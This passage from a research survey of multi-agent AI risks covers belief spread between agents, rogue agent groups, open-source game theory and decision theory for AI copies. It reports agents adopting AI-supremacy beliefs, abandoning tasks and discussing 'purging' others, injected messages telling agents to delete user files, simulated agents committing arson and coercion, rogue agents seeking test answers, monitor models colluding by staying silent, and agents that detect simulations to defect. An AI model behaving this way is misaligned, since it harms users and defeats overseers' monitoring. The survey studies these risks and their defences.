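A listener with good judgement can still tell the two cases apart. The lying scout contradicts other scouts, while the colleague with a hidden fact adds something nobody else has mentioned. The scout also gets caught repeatedly, so the listener can learn to ignore it. Mythos 5 did fairly well in both experiments, which suggests that better judgement can reduce both kinds of mistake. Anthropic also points to institutions that make people's trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions, and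 an agent has no reputation to protect if no one will remember it.

### How bad behaviour spreads between agents

In the cases so far, agents with good instructions made poor collective decisions. An agent can also pick up a bad goal from another agent and pass it on. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that making sure a model is safe at the end of training won't necessarily prevent this, because the bad values may appear long after deployment.

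In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread beliefs through a group of six agents working on a shared coding project. They gave one agent a belief to spread, such as a deep love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. That agent could only send messages. Another language model had rewritten that agent's instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread the belief best. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its memory file at the end clearly argued for the belief.

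Harmless beliefs spread among most of the models, but harmful ones spread less widely. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted the belief stopped working on their tasks, wrote files to preserve it and discussed "purging" agents that resisted. Both kinds of belief spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest.

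A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files, one of which was added to their instructions each time they started. Agents that had saved the message in that file infected their next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. The message keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, which takes two meetings at 55% and six at 17%. Some of these messages told agents to delete a user's files or run an unknown program. GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable to these as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer.

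The best defence was a short paragraph in each agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers developed new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Having a task helped too, mainly because infected agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. In a copy of a social network for agents, the researchers used the same methods to develop messages but could not produce one that spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

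That seems right for messages between strangers, but other results are less encouraging. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that leave bad goals in memory for their successors. Having a Claude Opus model check the memory reduced the spread only from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory still left it at 11%, because agents passed the goals on through files. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study, found that safety instructions and false memories of resisting an attack reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

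Agents may also behave worse without being told to. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues had language models play conversational games in which selfish choices hurt the group. The models became more antisocial after playing, especially when the researchers had steered the other players to act maliciously. Repeating a model's original instructions wasn't enough to prevent this.

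The start-up Emergence AI looked for a similar effect over a longer period. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a simulated town with more than 40 places, including libraries and a town hall, which the company uses to study changes that appear only over days or weeks. It ran five versions of the town, each with ten agents and the same rules, for up to 15 days, according to Root Nation's *Five AI Cities*. The table combines figures from Gizmodo and Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026):

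| Agents in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | No crime |
| GPT-5-mini | Almost none | Many agents died because they failed survival tasks |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes included coordinated arson |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All agents died within four days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven of the ten agents died |

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which committed no crimes among themselves, used coercion in the mixed town, a change it calls "normative drift". This change is better evidence of drift than the total of 352 crimes, since a mixture of peaceful and violent models would commit a middling number of crimes even if no agent influenced another. But the change was seen in only one mixed town, and the Claude agents may have been defending themselves rather than copying their neighbours. To separate the two explanations, the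 company could run the mixed town many times and include versions in which the other agents talk about crime but never threaten anyone.

### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson makes the broader claim that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them, and so will be more dangerous. The argument has three parts.

**Formation.** An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help, because such a goal takes more computing power, skill and access than an agent usually has. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, but they were only stuck on test questions. Anderson expects this to change as agents improve, because ordinary tasks will then rarely stop them.

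If agents with dangerously ambitious goals get stuck more often than others, they will be overrepresented among the agents looking for help. How much depends on how often ordinary agents get stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 1,000 has a dangerously ambitious goal and always gets stuck. If the other 999 get stuck 5% of the time, about 51 agents are stuck, and the ambitious one makes up 2% of them. If the others get stuck only 0.1% of the time, about two agents are stuck, and the ambitious one makes up half of them, but it also has far fewer potential recruits. Testers who keep giving agents impossible tasks would keep the ambitious share low, but that isn't a good reason to do it.

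**Drift.** Agents in a group may occasionally acquire new goals. Anderson argues that more ambitious goals should spread further because they give an agent more reason to seek influence. But Anderson calls this part more speculative and acknowledges that the OpenAI group stayed focused on getting the answers to its test. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that in the same incident, the message board made the agents' missions diverge and ideas evolved as agents passed them on. Both readings can be right, since most of the agents' new projects still served the old aim of passing the test.

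The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly provide evidence against beliefs becoming more ambitious as agents pass them along. The beliefs often became milder when agents restated them in their own words. A message about AI supremacy turned into one about waiting for people to set the goals, and a message about American dominance turned into one about the Linux software that the agents ran on. Messages kept their content best when they included an instruction to copy them word for word. This helped them spread without making them more ambitious.

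Anderson reasons that shutting groups down favours those that hide well and persist, and infers that the survivors will also be more ambitious. This inference is the weakest step in the argument. A group that seeks only test answers can hide just as well as one that seeks power, and probably better, since it needs less computing power and access and gives people fewer chances to notice it. Shutting groups down might therefore favour less ambitious groups. Anderson also worries that accounts of such incidents will enter future models' training data and make new groups more likely, but doesn't expect a large effect.

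The case for formation is therefore stronger than the case for drift or selection. Anderson accepts that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread both. The *Mind Viruses* experiments don't show whether they do, because the most ambitious beliefs tested were also the most harmful, and models may have rejected them for being harmful. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same instructions for spreading two harmless goals, such as recording the calls of one whale species and building a worldwide archive of whale calls.

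## Agents that can read each other's code

When three copies of Claude fought over one machine, each had reason to doubt any truce, because another copy could break it at any moment. People have the same problem with promises that nobody can enforce, because they can't inspect how someone else will decide. But if one program can read another's code before they interact, it may be able to check a promise instead of trusting it. Open-source game theory studies such interactions.

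### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player benefits from switching, even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

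In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and point out that it is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same rule in another programming language, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

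### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program's code is written. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

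Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but it is harder to see why. Each can cooperate only after proving that the other will, so each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% of whom guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

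The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that a proof system can prove S whenever it can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". For example, a system that could prove this statement when S is "2 + 2 = 5" could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A reliable system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, even though that seems safe to assume.

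For the two FairBots, let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues' proof goes as follows:

1. The code of the first FairBot guarantees that if there is a proof of B, then A is true. The code of the second guarantees that if there is a proof of A, then B is true.
2. So if there are proofs of both A and B, both statements are true.
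3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because they rely only on the code and ordinary logic. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The argument relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof avoids the endless waiting by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if there is a proof of L, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists. Together with L, this gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and by step 4 they then do. So if there is a proof of L, both FairBots cooperate. This statement is L, so we have proved L. Since a proof of L exists, both FairBots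 cooperate.

The same argument doesn't lead to defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch and colleagues also studied a program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. They suggest that this could apply to organisations too. Two companies that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal might stop once they open their records.

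When FairBot meets this friendlier program, FairBot defects and the other cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for one proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

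FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and offer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, which benefits its owner at the expense of theirs.

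### Reasoners with limited time

In Barasz and colleagues' proof, FairBot can search for proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considered a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two such FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The two programs can differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

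A small *k* can change the result. If proofs are limited to ten characters, Critch and colleagues' friendlier program can't prove that an unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets exploited.

A large *k* can make the search too slow to be practical. If the proof system uses 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters, far too many to try in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can start with the proof most likely to work. If each one first checks a ready-made proof that they both cooperate, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But the proof has to fit the details of both programs, which is easiest when the programmers follow a common standard, so this approach has some of CliqueBot's fragility.

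### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if each program runs the other, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

Suppose *ε* is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another. The chance that the chain continues past *n* programs is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for 100 programs and approaches zero as *n* grows. The chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

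A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the other program cooperates outright, and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.20, well below the 3 from cooperating. Oesterheld compares the simulating program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The simulating program copies a simulated move instead, so the players have to meet only once. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that the simulating program and a proof-based FairBot can also cooperate with each other.

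Simulation is harder to use in larger groups. If each of three programs runs both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth level has about 600. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that running just one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always work either, because if the first program sees the second defect, it can't tell whether the second is cheating or punishing the third for cheating.

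Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each program passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so they all stop. The first program can then look back over several levels to find which program defected first. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain some outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

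### Almost any outcome can be stable

Tennenholtz's idea also works in other games and with more players, which makes it less reassuring. He proved that any achievable outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, this payoff is 1. Economists call such results folk theorems because game theorists knew a similar one for repeated games before anybody published it.

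Players can sustain a chosen outcome by all submitting the same program, which lists each player's part and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If the programs' texts all match, everyone plays their part. If one player's text is different, the others carry out the punishment listed for that player.

The outcome can be unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program could have B always cooperate while A defects 60% of the time. A would average 4.2 and B 1.2. B would still have no reason to submit a different program, because the punishment would leave it with at most 1.

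An outcome can also be good for all the players and bad for everyone else. If the players are shops, their programs can enforce a cartel price the first time they meet, without watching each other for several rounds. Human businesses can already do something similar by promising to match competitors' prices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research showing that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. A shop that cuts its price gains no customers if all its rivals match the cut automatically. Programs can also shut out newcomers. Two delivery companies could have programs that share depots with each other and refuse everybody else, and a third company could not gain access by changing its own program.

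The folk theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes agents will reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including FairBot under another name. Programs that earned more became more common. Mutual defection was one of the equilibria, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging, but none of the eight programs was designed to demand an unfair share.

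### The race to commit first

Agents can also fail to settle on any of the available equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants, A and B, that must agree on a meeting time. A's owner prefers the first slot and B's owner prefers the second. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting.

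| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each owner expects the other's program to concede to a firm demand, both will submit programs that accept only their favourite slot, and both will get nothing. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help the assistants here, because neither program changes its demand in response to what it reads.

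In this example, the owners submit their programs at the same time. If A's owner could first publish a program that always chooses slot 1, B's owner could do no better than accept it, so A would get 3 and B would get 1. Each owner therefore wants to commit first, and readable code makes this easier because it makes the commitment believable.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this pressure could lead advanced AI systems to commit themselves before they have thought enough. Suppose two systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Both count a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they calculate fair shares slightly differently. When they later meet, each sees the other's "fair" demand as bullying, and both are already committed to fighting.

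Kokotajlo argues that systems clever enough to make such commitments might see the danger of committing too early and still do it, because each gains by binding itself before the other does, even though both would do better if both waited. Kokotajlo thinks people rarely get into fights this way because they can't easily make unbreakable commitments, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

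People sometimes make binding commitments they regret. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer was partly blamed for its bankruptcy. They also point out that a commitment may be believable only if no person can cancel it, which gives owners a reason to give their agents more control.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that programs include a way to renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their usual rules. If the result would be bad for both, and both programs name the same better outcome, they choose that instead. The two assistants that insisted on different slots could settle on slot 3 and get 1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, each owner would choose to include such a procedure.

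One of those assumptions is that the owners submit their programs simultaneously. An owner who can publish first has a reason to leave out the renegotiation procedure. If B knows that a clash will lead to slot 3, it gets a payoff of 1 whether or not it gives way, so A's demand for slot 1 no longer gives B a reason to yield. Renegotiation therefore works well against accidental clashes but less well against the race to publish first.

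Another remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect. When the delay ends, each side could confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others do. Somebody would have to enforce the delay, and agents might race over the final decision instead.

A third idea is for an agent to make its own commitment before looking at the other agent, so that the other can't gain by committing first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this, but its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small clash between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

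### When agents can see only part of the code

Real agents will often have only partial information about each other. They may know which company made the other agent, or have tested it on a few examples. Duclaux and colleagues used their eight programs to study how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They measured transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about which program it has met, to 1, where it knows exactly. They also varied how sure a program had to be before it cooperated.

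Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence to cooperate, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence cooperated from 0.14, or from 0.07 if the information came from the text of their code instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

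The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and the results of two match-ups assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no longer a single clear threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about cooperation that people don't want. AI companies may use one model to watch another and report bad behaviour. If both models prefer that neither reports the other, staying silent is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes easier the more they know about each other. A company might therefore want to limit what its monitoring model can learn about the model it watches. This conflicts with the usual advice to make AI systems as transparent as possible, though a company could still keep them transparent to people.

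### Would this work for neural networks?

Another program can read a language model's weights, but reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. In that case, FairBot would find no proof that the network will cooperate, so it would defect even if the network was going to cooperate.

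Language models also choose their words partly at random, but this is a smaller problem. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with at least a certain probability and, if it finds one, cooperates with that probability itself. If the probability is 95%, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time, but this still depends on finding the proof.

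Simulation looks more practical, because a program can run a neural network without understanding it. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, so an accurate simulation would need copies of all of these. Oesterheld's program also relies on programs being unable to tell a simulation from the real game. An agent that could tell might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, and some models in the vending-machine tests did recognise that they were in a simulation.

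Even code that is easy to understand is useful only if it is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Commenting on a 2023 post by the gears to ascension about Oesterheld's note, a user called Dagon similarly predicted that faked code or unequal computing power would easily bring back defection.

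Owners may also refuse to show the code, since AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their models' weights secret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

These problems are easier to solve if the agent stays private and writes a short public program to act for it. The other side then has to understand only the short program. On a blockchain, for example, many computers run the same public program, called a smart contract, so everyone can check which code is running. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts as a possible use of their work, along with climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones. A smart contract can bind an agent only in matters the contract controls, such as a payment, so it can't stop the agent from doing harm elsewhere.

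### Language models that write and read programs

This only works if language models can understand one another's programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to read each program and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

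The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and program names that hinted at the strategy. That fell to 84.2% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it can't have relied mainly on recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

These results are good but not good enough for an agent with a lot to lose. About one prediction in eight (12%) was wrong, and the test programs weren't written to deceive. FairBot, by contrast, never mistakes a defector for a cooperator if its proof system is reliable. The test also covered only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which is easier to predict than how it will respond to a program that reads its code.

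In a second experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while it played. After every match, the agents saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. Each pairing had ten runs of ten matches. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

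The deceptive agents tried more tricks but didn't do much better than their opponents. All three types scored best against the cooperative agents, which suggests that the cooperative agents gave up some points to their opponents, though their losses were moderate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common, and the result depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that cared only about their own score took over.

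The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves and don't need to see its code. Because each match lasted ten rounds, much of the cooperation may have come from repetition rather than from reading code. Matches with only one round would separate the two explanations, since the programs would have no earlier moves to respond to.

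Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also guaranteed that every program saw its opponent's real code. A harder test would let agents sometimes show one program and run another. Agents that kept cooperating with strangers in that test would probably be trusting too easily. It would be better if they cooperated only when they could independently check which program was running.

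## Copies that coordinate without exchanging messages

The simplest program in the previous section cooperated only with exact copies of itself, which it recognized by reading the other program's code. Two copies of a language model may be able to cooperate without reading code or exchanging messages. If each knows that the other runs the same model with the same instructions, it can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this expectation is a good reason to cooperate, and researchers have recently begun testing what language models do in this situation.

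### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Suppose two players who think exactly alike play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier. They will almost certainly make the same choice, so each will get 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, which seems to favour cooperating. But the usual argument for defecting still applies, because neither player can influence the other, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

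The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had introduced to philosophy ten years earlier. In that problem, you can take both an open box and a closed box, or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box therefore usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. But the money is already in place, so whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more. In the twins' dilemma, your twin's choice corresponds to the prediction.

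In all such problems, a choice is linked to the outcome by something other than its physical effects. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* gives voting as perhaps the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably includes people who decide much as you do.

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation with an argument he called "superrationality". If all the players are rational and know it, they will reach the same answer, so they should choose the answer that is best when everybody chooses it. Hofstadter tried this on 20 friends, who each made a single choice that counted against all 19 others, with the same payoffs in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, they would all have earned $57. Copies of a program have very good reason to think that they all reason the same way, but Hofstadter's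 friends had little.

### Why decision theorists disagree

Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected result, given that you do it. Cooperating is strong evidence that your twin cooperates too, so the theory recommends cooperation. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and since your choice doesn't affect your twin's, it recommends defection.

Evidential theorists can point out that their twins earn 3 points each, while causal twins earn 1. Causal theorists reply that a causal twin would have earned even less by cooperating, because its partner was going to defect anyway. They say an evidential twin gave up 2 points by cooperating, because its partner was going to cooperate anyway. In their view, it earned more than a causal twin because its partner cooperated, which it did nothing to bring about. The scores don't settle this dispute, because evidential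 theorists are comparing types of player, while causal theorists are comparing the options of one player whose partner has a fixed plan.

Causal theorists also have a well-known counterexample to evidential theory. In it, smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. Quitting would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't protect you from cancer. Evidential theory still seems to recommend quitting, which most people find absurd. Its defenders reply that someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the gene by smoking.

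Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best given that the same output appears wherever the procedure runs. You should therefore cooperate with your twin, who runs the same procedure, but you may as well smoke, because the gene doesn't run it. Both answers are attractive, but the theory needs an account of when two different programs run the same procedure. Two copies of a model with the same prompt clearly do, but it is much less clear whether a model and its successor do, or two companies' models that learned from similar text.

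Evidential and functional reasoning can also lead to different choices when an agent already knows its own position. In the earlier example based on the Hugging Face attack, an experiment cut one agent's chance of passing from 5% to zero and raised the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Suppose all 301 are copies, and somebody picks one at random to do the experiment. Their average chance of passing is about 6% if their shared procedure is to volunteer when picked, and 5% if it is to refuse. An agent following functional decision theory would therefore volunteer. An evidential agent that cares only about its own result would refuse, because it already knows that it was picked and that volunteering would cut its own chance to zero.

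Some of OpenAI's agents did make sacrifices of this kind, but nothing shows that they reasoned this way. They may instead have valued their copies' success, which would change the game's payoffs. If each twin counts the other's points as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other twin does, so even a causal reasoner would cooperate.

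### How alike is alike enough?

An evidential reasoner doesn't need a perfect copy. Let *q* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Then:

Cooperating is worth 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*

Defecting is worth 1*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means that *q* must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Probability of the same choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
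|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The phrase "whichever choice you make" is essential because a record of agreement justifies cooperating only if the other player's choice tends to change when yours does. Suppose you and a stranger have each independently defected in 95% of past games. Your choices matched about 90% of the time, well above the threshold. But if you cooperate today, the stranger still has only a 5% chance of cooperating.

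The calculation also assumes that a player who doesn't match you does the opposite. You might instead assume that a player who isn't following your reasoning will defect. Cooperating is still worth 3*q*, but defecting is now always worth 1, so the threshold drops to one third. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that language models usually make the second assumption but sometimes the first. Two evidential reasoners with the same information about how alike they are could therefore make different choices.

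### Agents that see only how alike they are

Agents will rarely be able to read all of each other's code, but they may learn roughly how similar they are, for example from a trusted third party. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied whether one noisy similarity score is enough for agents to cooperate.

In their simplest example, two owners each give an agent a threshold. Before choosing, each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if this total is no higher than its own threshold. The payoffs are the same as before, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. An agent therefore always gains 1 by defecting and 3 from its partner's cooperation.

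If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the agents always cooperate. If one owner tries to gain an advantage by choosing 0.9, both agents see a gap of 0.1. That owner's agent now cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time, which raises the owner's average payoff by 0.2. The other agent cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first owner's average payoff by 0.3. The first owner ends up with 2.9 instead of 3. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it also makes the agents less alike, so both owners choosing 1 is an equilibrium.

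The owners can reach this equilibrium without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. An owner's choice of threshold affects what the other agent sees and does, so a causal reasoner would also choose a threshold of 1. The dispute arises only for an agent that must choose when its actions can't affect its partner.

But cooperation isn't guaranteed. If both thresholds are zero or lower, both agents defect, and this is also an equilibrium. Any shared threshold in between is an equilibrium too. For example, if both thresholds are 0.5, the agents cooperate half the time.

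Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, agents can sustain every outcome, including unfair ones, that they could sustain by reading each other's code. But they also proved that a sensible measure rules out some unfair outcomes in symmetric games like this one. Such a measure treats the two players alike, rates copies as most similar and meets one more technical condition. Both players then earn the same in any equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. If one earned less, that player could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

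Learning to cooperate in this way was difficult. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which even cooperating took some skill. When the networks started from random settings and each learned its best response to the other, they generally defected, and none of the 26 runs led to cooperation. A network gains from cooperating with similar partners only if its partner already does the same, and neither network did so at the start.

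The researchers then gave each network preliminary training to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar partners and defect against different ones. After this stage, they cooperated almost fully with each other. They then trained selfishly against each other, and in 26 of 28 runs they still cooperated partially afterward. Their average payoff was slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

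*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a theory in which agents don't need a similarity score. Each agent treats itself as part of the world it is predicting, so its own plans help it predict what similar agents will do. This reasoning can also justify cooperation between twins.

### Options that stand out

Copies can also make the same choice without thinking about how alike they are. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, options that people choose because they stand out. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

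Focal points solve a different problem from the one in the twins' dilemma. Both visitors want to choose the same place, so a visitor who expects the other to be at the Eiffel Tower gains nothing by going elsewhere. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate gains by defecting, even if cooperation is the option that stands out.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared 16 language models with 301 people. They asked for an example of something, such as a city, a colour or a positive number, and then measured how often two people, or two runs of one model, gave the same answer:

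| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The models chose the number 1 about 6% of the time when nothing depended on matching, but 79% of the time when they had to match, so they weren't just repeating their favourite answers. They seem to have looked for the number that another player would find most obvious. Ballestero and colleagues told the models in some games that their partner was an identical copy, and in others that it was "another person". The models wrote about their partner differently in the two cases but did about equally well. Silent agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are reasoning about being copies.

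The last row of the table shows a milder form of the crowding problem described earlier, because the similarity that helps copies make the same choice also makes it harder for them to make different ones.

### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. In June 2025, another researcher gave Newcomb's problem to the models of the time, and all of them took one box.

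According to Epoch AI, the question set now has 407 questions with correct answers, which test whether a model understands decision theories, and 130 about which choices it favours. Anthropic used the set on Claude Opus 4.7. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more strongly.

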